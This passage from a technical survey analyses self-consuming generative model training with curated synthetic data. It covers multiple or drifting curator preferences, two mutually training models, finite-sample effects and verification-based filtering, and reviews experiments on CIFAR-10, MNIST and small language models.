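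At the maximum of G, no output has a selection weight above 1, including those that have disappeared. This condition settles which outputs survive. Add to the example an output C that both curators rate at 2.5, between their 3 and their 1. At the old limit (70 percent A, 30 percent B), the curators' averages are 2.4 and 1.6, so C has a weight of

0.6 · 2.5/2.4 + 0.4 · 2.5/1.6 = 1.25.

C spreads as soon as the model produces any of it, so two curators with opposite favourites end up with a model that produces only C. A then has a weight of 0.88 and B has a weight of 0.72, so neither can return. If both curators rated C below 2, C would disappear instead.

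Falahati and colleagues' second assumption excludes this case. They suggest treating such an output as an additional region, or widening the existing regions to include it. In this example, widening the regions until C is near-optimal for both curators would make the regions overlap, which violates the first assumption.

The same condition limits how much variety disagreement can sustain. With M curators, every surviving output must satisfy

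q₁e^(r₁(x))/E[e^(r₁)] + … + q_Me^(r_M(x))/E[e^(r_M)] = 1.

For two curators, this equation describes a straight line in the two values of e^r, and three outputs with unrelated ratings almost never lie on one line. So M curators normally preserve at most M kinds of output, where two outputs are the same kind if every curator rates them equally.

### Small pools favour the majority

All of these results concern the large-K limit, and with few candidates disagreement preserves much less. For K = 2, one round in the example changes the probability of A by

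a(1 − a)(q − ½).

When each pool has only two candidates, the option preferred by the curator who chooses more often takes over completely, even if the difference is slight. A rare B then meets only one rival, so its supporters can multiply its share by at most 1.5, compared with 3 in a very large pool. With K candidates, B survives only if curator 1 chooses less than 3/4 − 1/(2K) of the time.

| Candidates per pool | B disappears when curator 1 chooses | Final probability of A at 60% |
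|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 58.3% or more | 1 |
| 4 | 62.5% or more | 0.90 |
| 10 | 70% or more | 0.74 |
| Large-K limit | 75% or more | 0.70 |

Falahati and colleagues note that their comparison of the two regions also holds for a finite pool of K candidates, with an error of order √(log K/K). They also tested pools of 16 to 1,024 candidates, and the results were nearly identical for pools of 256 or more. Neither check shows that the comparison holds for pools of two to four candidates, the sizes that people usually judge.

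### What the experiments found

In the simplest experiment, the candidates are points in a plane, and each curator's reward is minus the squared distance from a favourite point, either (2, 2) or (8, 8). In each of 50 rounds, Falahati and colleagues drew 100 candidates, picked from them 500 times and refitted the model. With two curators choosing equally often, the model kept a cluster near each favourite, whereas with one curator it contracted to a single narrow cluster. The model could represent one bell curve for the first ten rounds and two after that, so the later number of curves matched the number of preferences by design.

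When they moved the favourites closer together, the two clusters merged into a compromise at a distance of about 2. The condition on selection weights predicts something similar. If the whole model sits at the midpoint between favourites a distance d apart, a point s away from it along the line that joins them has a weight of

e^(−s²) · cosh(sd).

This never exceeds 1 if d is at most √2 ≈ 1.41, and the model's outputs then converge to the midpoint. Beyond √2 the outputs split into two groups, which at d = 2 already lie within 5 percent of the favourites.

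In a numerical test of the large-K update, region 1's share stayed within the theoretical bounds. For example, with q = 0.1 and a distance of 6, it was 0.095, between bounds of 0.093 and 0.101. Probability outside the regions decayed exponentially. According to the paper's text, it decayed about ten times faster at a distance of 8 than at 2, but the paper's table shows nearly the same rate at all distances, so it is unclear how distance affects the rate.

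For images, Falahati and colleagues ran Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set-up for 25 rounds. Each curator's reward was the classifier's probability for one class. FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Class entropy is 0 when all the images belong to one class and 2.30 when they are spread evenly over all ten.

| Curators | FID | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
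| One | 100.0 | 0.03 |
| Two, 20:80 | 85.3 | 0.11 |
| Two, 30:70 | 83.2 | 0.04 |
| Two, 40:60 | 80.2 | 0.79 |
| Two, 50:50 | 77.6 | 1.10 |
| Three, equal | 64.2 | 1.36 |
| Four, equal | 44.5 | 1.67 |
| Five, equal | 35.9 | 1.69 |

More curators meant more variety, as the theory predicts. This added variety probably explains part of the improvement in FID, because the real images cover all ten classes. The unequal splits fit the theory less well. If each class had kept its curator's share, the 30:70 split would have an entropy of 0.61. The measured value of 0.04 means one class made up more than 99 percent of the images. Leakage, a small pool or sampling error could each have caused this, and the experiment does not separate them.

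Falahati and colleagues also used three reward models trained on human judgments of images. FID ended at roughly 60 to 72 with one reward model, 52 to 58 with two and 44 with all three. A reward's variance persisted mainly when that reward was used for selection. The variance of the aesthetic score fell to about its single-curator level when only the other two rewards were used.

Two experiments used text. In the first, curators with different target lengths selected output from a small GPT-2 model, and its output lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. The loop added new text to a pool of 1,000 human-written passages, so it was not purely self-consuming. The second ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, through 30 rounds of 500 continuations each. Continuations were selected for helpfulness, for safety, or for one of the two at random with equal probability.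 Selecting only for helpfulness reduced safety, and selecting only for safety reduced helpfulness, while the mixture kept both at competitive levels. About 60 percent of the word pairs in the mixture's output were distinct, compared with 47 to 49 percent under a single reward.

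## What if preferences shift or several models interact?

Ferbach and colleagues proved that, for a single model with a fixed reward, the loop optimizes its curator's preferences. Wei and colleagues let users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) let two models train on each other's outputs.

### Preferences that follow the model

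Wei and colleagues describe every output x by a feature vector φ(x) of length 1, which might hold a classifier's scores for the objects or topics in x. A vector w of length at most 1 represents the users' tastes. The reward of x is the inner product ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, so users like outputs whose features point in the same direction as w. They pick from K candidates by Luce's rule with weights e^(τ⟨w, φ(x)⟩), where τ measures how sharply choices depend on the reward. After each retraining, their tastes move:

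wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) · wₜ + β · (average of φ(x) under pₜ₊₁).

The drift rate β is at most 1, and β = 0 would mean fixed preferences. Wei and colleagues motivate the drift with an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. The experiment supports some drift towards a model's output, but not this specific formula.

The running example fits this model if A has features (1, 0), B has features (0, 1), τ is log 3 and users start with w = (1, 0). They then favour A by 3 to 1. But the model initially produces B 90 percent of the time, so what they see pulls them towards B. In the large-K limit, the probability of A develops as follows:

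| Round | Fixed preferences | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

At β = 0.3, A becomes common before users stop liking it. At β = 0.4, users stop liking A before it becomes common, and the loop converges to B, the output they originally liked less.

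### Why can any output win?

Without reference data, a model that produces only one output x is in equilibrium with the preference vector w = φ(x), for any x. Users have nothing to choose between, so retraining leaves the model unchanged. The model's average feature vector is φ(x), which already equals w, so preferences don't change either.

Under a fixed reward, such a fixed point is unstable unless x has the highest reward. When tastes drift, every output x has the highest reward under its accompanying tastes, w = φ(x), because x scores 1 and any output with different features scores less. Other equilibria exist, such as an even mixture of A and B with w = (½, ½), which gives both the same reward, but this one is unstable because a slight tilt towards either output grows.

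Theorem 3.3 of Wei and colleagues gives initial conditions that lock in a particular output x. Let γ be the margin by which x beats its closest rival when w = φ(x). The conditions are:

1. The initial preference vector lies within γ/4 of φ(x).
2. All other outputs together have probability at most ε, where ε is smaller than ½, γ/8 and 1 − λ.

Here λ is the earlier upper bound on the ratio between two outputs' selection weights, evaluated at a reward gap of γ/2. The total probability of the other outputs then shrinks each round to at most λ/(1 − ε) times its previous value, and the users' tastes converge to φ(x).

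The proof shows that once both conditions hold, they continue to hold. While w is within γ/4 of φ(x), the reward of x exceeds that of every other output by at least γ/2, so x gains probability. While the other outputs have total probability at most ε, the model's average feature vector is within 2ε of φ(x). Since 2ε is less than γ/4, the drift cannot move w more than γ/4 away from φ(x).

When different outputs have features at right angles (γ = 1), these conditions require x to start with more than 87.5 percent of the probability even in the most favourable case. With K = 2 and τ = 5, the value used in the main experiments, x must start with about 99.996 percent. The theorem therefore covers models that have already nearly collapsed, and does not determine which output wins from a mixed start, as in the table above.

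The theorem also requires that no other output share the features of x. An output y with the same features always has the same reward, so a small shift from x to y is permanent, just as it is between equally rated outputs under a fixed reward. This failure is mild because x and y can still lock in as a group.

Continuous outputs raise a more serious problem. Wei and colleagues extend the theorem to them by assuming a reward gap at every scale, meaning that all preference vectors sufficiently close to φ(x) rank a small neighbourhood of x above everything outside a somewhat larger one. But their assumption also implies that some outputs outside the larger neighbourhood have features within that same distance of φ(x). A preference vector equal to the features of such an output ranks that output first, which contradicts the required ranking. The assumption can therefore hold only if x has no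 close neighbours, which rules out outputs that vary continuously around x. When outputs do vary continuously around x, a slight change in initial preferences can make the loop settle on a neighbour of x instead.

### What does the loop still optimize?

Each round still raises the average reward, or leaves it unchanged, when measured by the tastes used for that round's picks. But as tastes shift, gains in different rounds are measured against different rewards. In the example with β = 0.4, the average reward under the users' original tastes starts at 0.1, rises for three rounds and then falls to 0.

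A different quantity does rise throughout. It does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the two update rules. Write m(p) for the average feature vector under p, and let

G(p, w) = ⟨w, m(p)⟩ − ½|w|².

Retraining cannot lower the first term, which is the average reward under current tastes, and does not affect the second. G also equals ½|m(p)|² − ½|w − m(p)|², so for a fixed model it rises when w moves towards m(p). Its largest possible value is ½, which it reaches whenever the model produces only outputs with identical features and the users' tastes match them. The coupled loop thus increases agreement between users and model. All n single-output equilibria have the same value of G, and whichever output the model ends up producing, users are fully satisfied by their own final standards.

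### How much reference data makes the outcome unique?

With a reference share α, Theorem 3.9 guarantees a single equilibrium, which the loop approaches geometrically from any initial model and any initial tastes, if

(1 − α) · (L + 4τR²) < 1.

Here R is e^(2τ), and L is the constant from the condition for fixed preferences. The added term accounts for a second way a difference between two models can persist, in which the models shape different preferences and those lead to different picks. The drift rate β does not appear in the condition, so it does not affect whether the theorem applies, only how fast the loop converges.

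For τ = 5, the condition allows about one curated sample in ten billion. The true requirement can be much weaker. Take A and B with features at right angles, a reference that contains them equally often, and the large-K limit. A direct calculation shows that the equilibrium is unique exactly when

α ≥ τ/(τ + 2),

or about 71 percent for τ = 5. With only half reference data, the model settles at 73 percent A if both the initial model and the users' initial tastes lean towards A, and at 73 percent B if they lean towards B.

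### Choosing the reference data

If reference data can determine where the loop settles, a developer can choose that data to protect particular kinds of output at the lowest cost. Suppose frogs must make up at least 8 percent of a model's images. A model at equilibrium is a mixture of reference data, with share α, and curated picks. In the worst case the picks contain no frogs, so it is enough that α · p_ref(frog) ≥ 0.08. For a general feature direction v and threshold θ, the condition is

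α · (average of ⟨v, φ(x)⟩ under p_ref) + (1 − α) · (smallest value of ⟨v, φ(x)⟩) ≥ θ.

For a fixed α, this condition and the cost of collecting the data are both linear in the reference probabilities, provided each kind of output has a fixed price per sample. A linear program therefore finds the cheapest reference distribution that meets all thresholds, and Wei and colleagues solve this program for each α in a grid. With L protected features, an optimal reference needs at most L + 1 kinds of output.

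The guarantee holds even without the unique equilibrium of Theorem 3.9, which the paper assumes. Every model after the first round is such a mixture, so if the fit is exact, the thresholds hold in every round, for any α and any tastes. This is useful because the experiments use far less reference data than Theorem 3.9 requires.

### Experiments with drifting preferences

In the main experiment, Wei and colleagues took an image generator already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained it for 20 rounds. In each round it produced 10,000 images, and simulated users (τ = 5, β = 0.01) selected 5,000 of them. The share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent when the users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. When half the training data consisted of real images drawn evenly from all ten classes, the share of airplanes levelled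 off at around 50 percent. When real images made up 90 percent of the data, the classes stayed close to even under both initial preferences. A second type of image generator reached 58 to 59 percent airplanes after ten rounds of training on curated images alone, in three runs with different random seeds.

These runs provide little evidence about shifting tastes because the reward is nearly fixed. At β = 0.01, the original preference vector still has a weight of 82 percent after 20 rounds. The near-even proportions with 90 percent reference data are also weak evidence for a unique equilibrium, because with an exact fit two such runs can never differ by more than 0.1 in total variation, whatever their users prefer. In a more informative run with β = 0.3, the mixed output at first shifted users' tastes away from airplanes and slowed the concentration on them. Once airplanes had become common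 enough, they shifted tastes back, and the concentration continued. The two-output example behaves the same way at that drift rate.

To test the linear program, Wei and colleagues required at least 8 percent each of frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They priced these classes at 25 to 30 per image, compared with 1 for airplanes and automobiles. After 20 rounds, the results were:

| Reference data | Reference share | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
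|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over classes | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Even over classes | 80% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed reference met every threshold at about two thirds of the cost of the even reference that also met them. It was about 24 percent each of the four protected classes and 3 percent automobiles. It contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so nothing in the design prevents those classes from disappearing. The program chose the smallest reference share for which it found a solution. The protected classes require the same number of images at any share, so a larger share only adds filler.

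The text experiment used GPT-2 and AG News, a set of news texts on four topics. When the model trained only on curated data and the initial preference was for sports, sports made up more than 90 percent of its output after ten rounds. The model's fit to its training data was far from exact, since its topics were uneven even when it trained only on evenly distributed reference data.

That undermined the design method. Wei and colleagues wanted the model to produce at least 15 percent world news. With evenly balanced reference data, GPT-2 had produced only about 37.5 percent of the level the theory predicts, so they raised the program's target to 40 percent. The resulting reference data made up 90 percent of each training set and was about 44 percent world news, but the model produced only 14 percent.

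### Two models that train on each other

Zhang and colleagues study two models that each train on a mix of real data, unselected synthetic data and curated synthetic data. A fixed fraction of each model's synthetic data comes from the other model. The pair might be two text generators, or an image generator and a captioning model that supply each other's inputs.

Within each pool, the picks still have at least as high an average reward as the candidates, by the standards of whoever picked them. But a model's training set now also contains outputs that other users selected from another model. If both models train on the same even mixture of the two sets of picks, they become identical after one round and then behave like one model with two disagreeing curators. With the opposite tastes of the earlier example, both models settle at half A and half B in the large-K limit, whereas a model trained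 only on its own users' picks would have converged to those users' favourite.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general convergence result by tracking the models' parameters instead of their output distributions. They assume each model's training loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Theorem 3.6 is simplest when the same constants apply to both models. Let s be the largest distance either model's best fit can move when the pair's combined parameters move by one unit. If s is below 1/4, the models converge to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies their distance from it by at most 3s/(1 − s). Real data does not change in response to the models, so a large enough share of it in training brings s below 1/4. The theorem holds whether the models update simultaneously or in turn. Neural networks generally do not have strongly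 convex losses, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify for modern networks.

### When does more curation lower the reward?

Zhang and colleagues then ask what happens at the stable point if a developer adds slightly more curated data to one model's training set and keeps the rest fixed. They measure success by the average reward on a fixed set of test inputs. According to their Theorem 4.5, the change in this reward is proportional to

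⟨g, S·d⟩.

The vector g is the direction in parameter space that raises the reward fastest, and d is the direction in which the curated data pushes the model. The matrix S converts this push into the eventual shift, after the two models have responded to each other. For an isolated model whose curators use the same reward as the test, d points almost the same way as g, and more curation helps.

With two models, curation can backfire because d points away from g, which happens when much of the curated data reflects the tastes of the other model's users. It can also backfire when d points in a helpful direction but S turns it into a harmful one. To demonstrate this, Zhang and colleagues describe a text model and an image model by two coordinates each. The reward is the text model's first coordinate. Curated captions push the text model by (1, −1), so their direct effect is to raise the reward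 by 1. Captions follow images exactly, and images respond to captions through a matrix W. The eventual shift θ solves

θ = Wθ + (1, −1).

For the paper's matrix, with rows (−9/7, 6/7) and (6/7, 3/7), the solution is (−0.5, −2.5), and the reward falls by half a unit.

But the loop in this example never reaches that point. One eigenvalue of W is about −1.64, so each pass through the two models reverses a deviation in that direction and makes it 64 percent larger. The example therefore violates the convergence condition that Theorem 4.5 relies on.

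Setting both rows of W to (0, 0.6) repairs this. The loop then converges, and the shift is again (−0.5, −2.5). The image model carries 60 percent of the text model's second coordinate into both of its own coordinates, and the captions then copy the images. The initial push of −1 in the second coordinate accumulates to −1/(1 − 0.6) = −2.5. 60 percent of that, or −1.5, reaches the first coordinate and outweighs the direct gain of 1. If both models start at zero and update simultaneously, the reward is above its starting value for six rounds and below it from the seventh, so a developer who evaluated the extra curation early would conclude that it had worked.

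The repaired example also lies outside Theorem 3.6, because the captions respond too strongly to the images. In linear examples of this kind, the theorem's condition keeps the product of the two models' responses below 1/16. The matrix S can then reverse the effect only if the cosine of the angle between g and d is below 1/15, so the curated data was hardly helping to begin with. Substantial reversals of this type therefore require stronger coupling than the theorem allows.

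### Experiments with two models

In a simulation with 24 parameters per model, Zhang and colleagues varied the coupling strength while the curated data always pushed in a locally helpful direction. Under strong coupling, increasing the curation of one model lowered the other model's reward. The curated model's own reward still rose at both coupling strengths for which they plot it.

In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, a model's own reward did fall in one case. The experiment used two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. Each training set had 4,000 real and 4,000 curated images. Zhang and colleagues then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's set, which raised its curated share to 60 percent. The warm model's reward rose when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool model, and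 fell when that share was larger.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the two tastes, with the extra data pushing the warm model away from what its users wanted as more of the curated images came from the cool model. The experiment is therefore evidence about curation by people with other preferences and does not isolate the distortion by S. When the two models were strongly coupled in both directions, neither produced high-reward images, and extra curation made little difference. Zhang and colleagues describe their set-ups as stress tests, and some of the resulting images were almost monochrome.

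A last experiment suggests that such influence can be hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, one to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each trained only on data generated by the other. Each model's reward hardly changed on its own kind of input but improved on the other model's kind, so training had changed both models in ways that their usual tests did not detect.

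## Do the results hold with finite samples and trained networks?

A real loop can select only among outputs that its model has actually drawn, so the guarantee that it finds the best outputs fails when those outputs are rare. If a set of outputs has probability m, a sample of N independent draws misses it completely with probability

(1 − m)^N.

With m = one in a million and N = 50,000, the chance that the sample contains none of these outputs is about 95 percent. A model that exactly copies the frequencies in its training set then gives them probability zero from that round on, so the loop optimizes only over the outputs it drew. Those outputs can still include very good ones, because 50,000 draws contain at least one from the best ten-thousandth of the initial model's outputs more than 99 percent of the time.

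The curator must also pick the best output once it appears. In their main experiment, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. Suppose each kept image comes from its own pool of twenty. If the best output's reward is one unit above all others, the curator picks it one time in eight. Its overall chance of reaching the first training set is then about 0.6 percent.

### Losses by chance

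An output that does reach the training set may vanish in the next round. Suppose the model copies its training set exactly and each round again collects a large number of picks. An output that occurs once in the set will occur H times on average in the next one, where H is its selection weight, but the actual number varies by chance. The probability s that its copies never die out satisfies

s = 1 − e^(−H·s),

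because the output survives only if at least one of its copies has surviving copies of its own. Biologists use the same calculation for a new beneficial mutation. For an output whose reward exceeds all others by a fixed gap, it gives:

| Reward gap | Chance of survival, K = 2 | Chance of survival, large-K limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1 | 56% | 92% |
| 3 | 77% | nearly 100% |

When people choose from pairs, an output that is slightly better than everything else therefore usually disappears if it starts as a single copy.

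Finite samples also blur small differences in reward. In the infinite-sample theory, any positive gap decides which output takes over. Now let two outputs start equally common, with a small gap Δ between their rewards and N picks per round. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the worse one a probability of about

1/(1 + e^(NΔ))

of taking over in the large-K loop. With 2,500 picks, this is 8 percent for a gap of 0.001 and 44 percent for a gap of 0.0001. Reward errors much smaller than 1/N therefore matter less than the infinite-sample results suggest, because chance largely decides such close contests anyway.

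With finite samples, outputs with exactly equal rewards no longer keep their initial proportions. If N outputs are picked each round, the probability that two random outputs from this group differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/N per round on average, until only one output remains. With 2,500 picks per round, this probability takes about 1,700 rounds to halve, so the effect is negligible in experiments that last ten or twenty rounds.

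### What changes when a network generalizes?

Real networks can also produce outputs that resemble their training data without occurring in it, which can bring back what a sample missed. In the earlier example with a standard normal model and reward r(x) = x, the mean rises by 1 per round in the large-K limit and reaches 10 after ten rounds. The initial model produces values above 10 with a probability of only about 10⁻²³. The largest of 50,000 initial draws is typically about 4.1, and a model that only copied its samples could never exceed that value. If a developer instead fits a normal distribution to the picks in each round, the new distribution extends beyond the data, and the mean keeps rising much as the infinite-sample theory predicts.

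Generalization can also make the theory inapplicable. If a network produces outputs that the initial model could not, their rewards may exceed r*, which the theory treats as the maximum, or fall below those of anything the curator picked. For example, if the picks form two separate groups, a single bell curve fitted to both puts much of its probability in the gap between them.

The expectation-maximization argument bounds this damage in the large-K limit, but only if the new model fits the full distribution of picks at least as well as the old one did. A developer has only a sample of picks, and a network that memorizes 2,500 images may fit those images better than the old model but fit the full distribution worse, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

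### Stability theorems for restricted models

Two theorems drop the assumption that the model can represent any distribution, but both concern loops without a curator. Bertrand and colleagues describe the model by a vector of parameters θ, such as a network's weights. Let θ* be the parameters that give real data the highest average log-probability, and let λ be the ratio of synthetic to real data in each round. The result depends on three quantities:

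- c, the curvature of the average log-probability at θ*, which measures how sharply it falls as θ moves away;
- L, how quickly the curvature of log p_θ(x) can change from one output x to another;
- ε, the Wasserstein distance between the best model and the real data, which is the smallest average distance one must move outputs to turn one distribution into the other.

Write k = Lε/c. This number is zero if the best model matches the real data perfectly. Theorem 1 of Bertrand and colleagues states that, near θ*, each round multiplies the distance from θ* by a factor of at most about

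λ(1 + k) / (1 − λ(1 + k)),

which is below 1 if λ(1 + k) < 1/2. Theorem 2.2 of Ferbach and colleagues improves the factor to

λ(1 + k) / (1 + λ(1 − k)),

which is below 1 if λ < 1/(2k), provided that k < 1. For k = 0.1, the first theorem allows synthetic data to make up 31 percent of the training set, and the second allows 83 percent. When k is zero, the improved factor is exactly the synthetic share λ/(1 + λ), the same rate as in the uncurated loop with an exact fit. Ferbach and colleagues also state the result for distributions: the KL divergence from the best model shrinks at the square of this rate.

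Both proofs compare the curvature of the log-probability on real data with its curvature on the model's own data. Bertrand and colleagues use only an upper bound on the ratio of the two. Ferbach and colleagues also use the fact that this ratio is close to 1 when the best model is close to the real data, so their result allows much more synthetic data.

Neither theorem applies to the curated loop. With a curator, θ* is no longer a fixed point, because selection moves a model that starts at θ* towards higher rewards. Both theorems also assume unlimited samples and a starting point close to θ*.

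Bertrand and colleagues remove the assumption of unlimited samples in their Theorem 2. They assume that training on n samples gives parameters within some distance e of those that unlimited data would give, where e consists of an optimization error and a term of order 1/√n. If each round multiplies existing deviations by at most ρ < 1, the distance from θ* after t rounds is at most

e · (1 + ρ + … + ρᵗ) + ρᵗ · (initial distance).

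For ρ = 0.8, errors from all rounds therefore add up to at most 5e. The bound e grows slightly with the number of rounds, as √(log t), because it must hold in all of them. The theorem shows that errors do not build up, but it assumes that each round's error is small. Bertrand and colleagues call this assumption relatively strong, since such guarantees usually concern a model's loss and not its parameters.

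Gillman and colleagues adapt this theorem to loops that correct synthetic data before training. Their idealized correction replaces the current model's distribution p with (p + γp*)/(1 + γ), where p* is the best model's distribution and γ ≥ 0 is the strength of the correction. This divides the factor ρ by 1 + γ. It also relaxes the condition on λ, allowing twice as much synthetic data per real item when correction is strong. Their proof shows that any amount of correction lowers an upper bound on the error. The error itself may not be smaller, so the proof does not establish their conclusion that any amount of correction gives a better model than none. Correction also differs from selection by reward, because it pulls the model towards θ*, whereas a curator may pull it away.

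### Filtering with finite samples

Some theorems do combine selection with finite samples, but they replace Luce's rule with a check that accepts or rejects each output. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that answers a fixed set of prompts. In each round, the model generates k responses per prompt, and a perfect checker looks for a correct one. If there is none, the prompt goes to an outside source, such as a human annotator, which correctly answers at least a fraction β of the prompts it receives. The correct synthetic responses and all outside answers, right or wrong, join the accumulated training data.

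Their Theorem 6 guarantees that, after on the order of log(1/ε)/β rounds, the final model answers a random prompt from the set correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. For 10,000 prompts, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, 58 rounds with 174 responses per prompt are enough, and the guarantee fails with probability at most 1/58. The outside answers supply correct responses that the model would almost never produce through sampling alone.

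These outside answers have a fixed total weight in each round's new data, so each one counts for more as fewer prompts remain unsolved. One correct answer therefore eventually outweighs earlier wrong ones, and the model then produces it often enough for the checker to find it among k responses. The theorem still assumes an exact fit, so it addresses finite sampling but not the limits of trained networks.

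For linear regression, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* has finite-sample results with a checker that can be wrong. The model here is a vector of coefficients, and the checker accepts a synthetic data point if it lies close enough to the prediction from the checker's own coefficients. Suppose the checker's bias is negligible and filtering multiplies the random error of the first estimate in one direction by m < 1. Up to a small remainder, the squared error in that direction changes from

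1/μ² to m/n₁ + m²/μ²,

in units of the noise variance. Here n₁ is the number of accepted synthetic points, and μ² measures how much the real data reveal about that direction. The estimate improves if n₁ > mμ²/(1 − m²). For m = 0.8, this takes about 2.2 accepted points for every real observation, if each real observation has unit length and probes only one direction.

Over many rounds, the estimate's drift towards the checker's coefficients also limits the error from sampling noise. If every round accepts the same number of points, n, the long-run squared distance from the checker's coefficients is at most proportional to 1/n. If the number accepted per round grows without limit, that distance goes to zero. Without a checker, errors from successive rounds accumulate because nothing pulls the estimate back. Selection can therefore stabilize a finite-sample loop, but the estimate may settle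 near coefficients that differ from the true ones.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how accurate a checker must be for a single round of training on synthetic labels. If it keeps correct labels with probability φ and incorrect ones with probability ψ, training succeeds when the original error rate is below

1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The threshold is the generator error rate below which correct labels outnumber incorrect ones after filtering. If the filter keeps 90 percent of correct labels (φ = 0.9) and 30 percent of incorrect ones (ψ = 0.3), the threshold is 75 percent, so even a generator that is usually wrong can be useful. With unlimited data, the trained classifier agrees with the best possible one on every input when the error rate is below the threshold, and on no inputs when it is above. The theorem does not cover finite samples, but simulations with finite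 data showed the same sharp transitions.

Feng and colleagues also measured how much a selector could gain from a small pool of candidate answers. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. With a tolerance of 1 percent, its single answer was correct 20.2 percent of the time. When it kept 50 candidates, at least one was correct 60.4 percent of the time, but the candidate it ranked highest by its own probabilities was correct only 19.2 percent of the time.

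Zhang and colleagues' 2026 analysis of Luce-rule selection with restricted models does not quantify the difference between a finite training set and the full distribution. They list finite-sample effects among its limitations and call for error bounds that also include optimizer noise.

### Experiments with points in the plane

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop with real networks, where samples are finite and fits are imperfect. Their simplest experiments used a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step. They first trained it on 5,000 real points. In each later round, the model generated 10,000 points, and pairwise comparisons selected 5,000 of them for the next training set.

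The first dataset was the mixture of eight bell curves, with a reward that fell by ten units for each unit of distance outside the region of equally rated points. After five training rounds, including the first on real data, the model trained only on curated points had concentrated on the favoured curve. This agrees with the theory for pairs, under which a favoured region that starts with an eighth of the probability and always wins against the rest should have 88 percent after four rounds of selection and 99 percent after five.

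The second dataset, two moons, consists of two interleaved crescents. The reward was proportional to a classifier's probability that a point belonged to one particular crescent, and the curated loop collapsed to that crescent. When real points made up half of each training set, both experiments remained stable, with more points in high-reward regions than the original data had.

### Experiments with images

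For CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues started with a flow-matching model trained on the 50,000 real training images. This kind of model learns to move random noise continuously towards images. They computed the rewards with a separate classifier that had 92.39 percent accuracy on test images, and they ran three versions of the loop.

In the first, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the generator collapsed to airplanes. This confirms the predicted direction of change, but Ferbach and colleagues do not compare its speed with the formula for H. That would be a stricter test, because the predicted speed depends strongly on K. If the classifier were always certain and the fit were exact, the share of airplanes would rise in the first round from 10 to 19 percent with pairs (K = 2) and from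 10 to 82 percent with pools of twenty (K = 20).

In the second version, which used the classifier's confidence as the reward, the class proportions became increasingly unequal. The reward favoured no class explicitly, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and selection amplifies this difference. The reward was fifteen times the confidence, so a difference of 0.05 in confidence changes the odds between two images by a factor of about 2.1 per round in the large-K limit. A developer who filters for "clear" images could therefore unintentionally change what the images show.

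The third version was the same experiment with two thirds real data (λ = 1/2), which kept the proportions roughly even.

In the first two versions, FID (the distance between generated and real images) rose sharply. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to unequal class proportions rather than worse images. They note that in the airplane run, FID stopped rising when the share of airplanes reached its maximum. Precision, which measures how many generated images resemble real ones, increased in all three versions.

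Selection may not have caused the rise in precision. Bertrand and colleagues had already seen precision rise when they retrained the same type of generator on mixtures of real and unselected synthetic CIFAR-10 images. None of the three versions kept 2,500 images at random, so the results don't separate the effect of selection from that of repeated training on a small synthetic set.

The errors that the main theorems leave out can ruin a generator even without selection. In theory, a generator retrained on its own unselected samples doesn't change. In the experiments of Bertrand and colleagues, every generator retrained only on its own unselected images got worse, on both CIFAR-10 and a dataset of faces. Even with real data in every round, one diffusion model stayed stable on faces only when there was less than half as much synthetic data as real data. On CIFAR-10, the same type of model stayed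 stable with equal amounts.

The main CIFAR-10 figures of Ferbach and colleagues each show a single run, because twenty rounds took about 22 hours on an A100 GPU. An appendix reports three repeats of the confidence experiment that used no real data, with little variation between runs. The paper reports no repeats of the airplane experiment or the experiment with real data.

### Tests by other groups

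Other groups have observed the same concentration on CIFAR-10. Falahati and colleagues found it with a single curator, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* reports it in runs with honest comparisons. These runs are independent, but they all use the same dataset of small images and classifier-based rewards.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* tests a different image loop, on MNIST handwritten digits. A generator trained on 500 real images produced new ones, and a checker, a network trained to distinguish real from synthetic images, selected the most realistic 10 percent for each digit. Without this per-digit selection, easily generated digits would have dominated the training set. After 40 rounds, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality deteriorated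 severely. But the strongest checker had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the generator improved partly because the selection gave it information about those images. With weaker checkers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

Evidence from language models is less direct. In Falahati and colleagues' runs with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, loops with a single fixed reward produced less varied text than the loop with two rewards. In a one-round summarization experiment with Llama-2, Feng and colleagues found that selection by the newer Llama-3 gave worse results than selection by Llama-2 itself, so a stronger model is not always a better curator.

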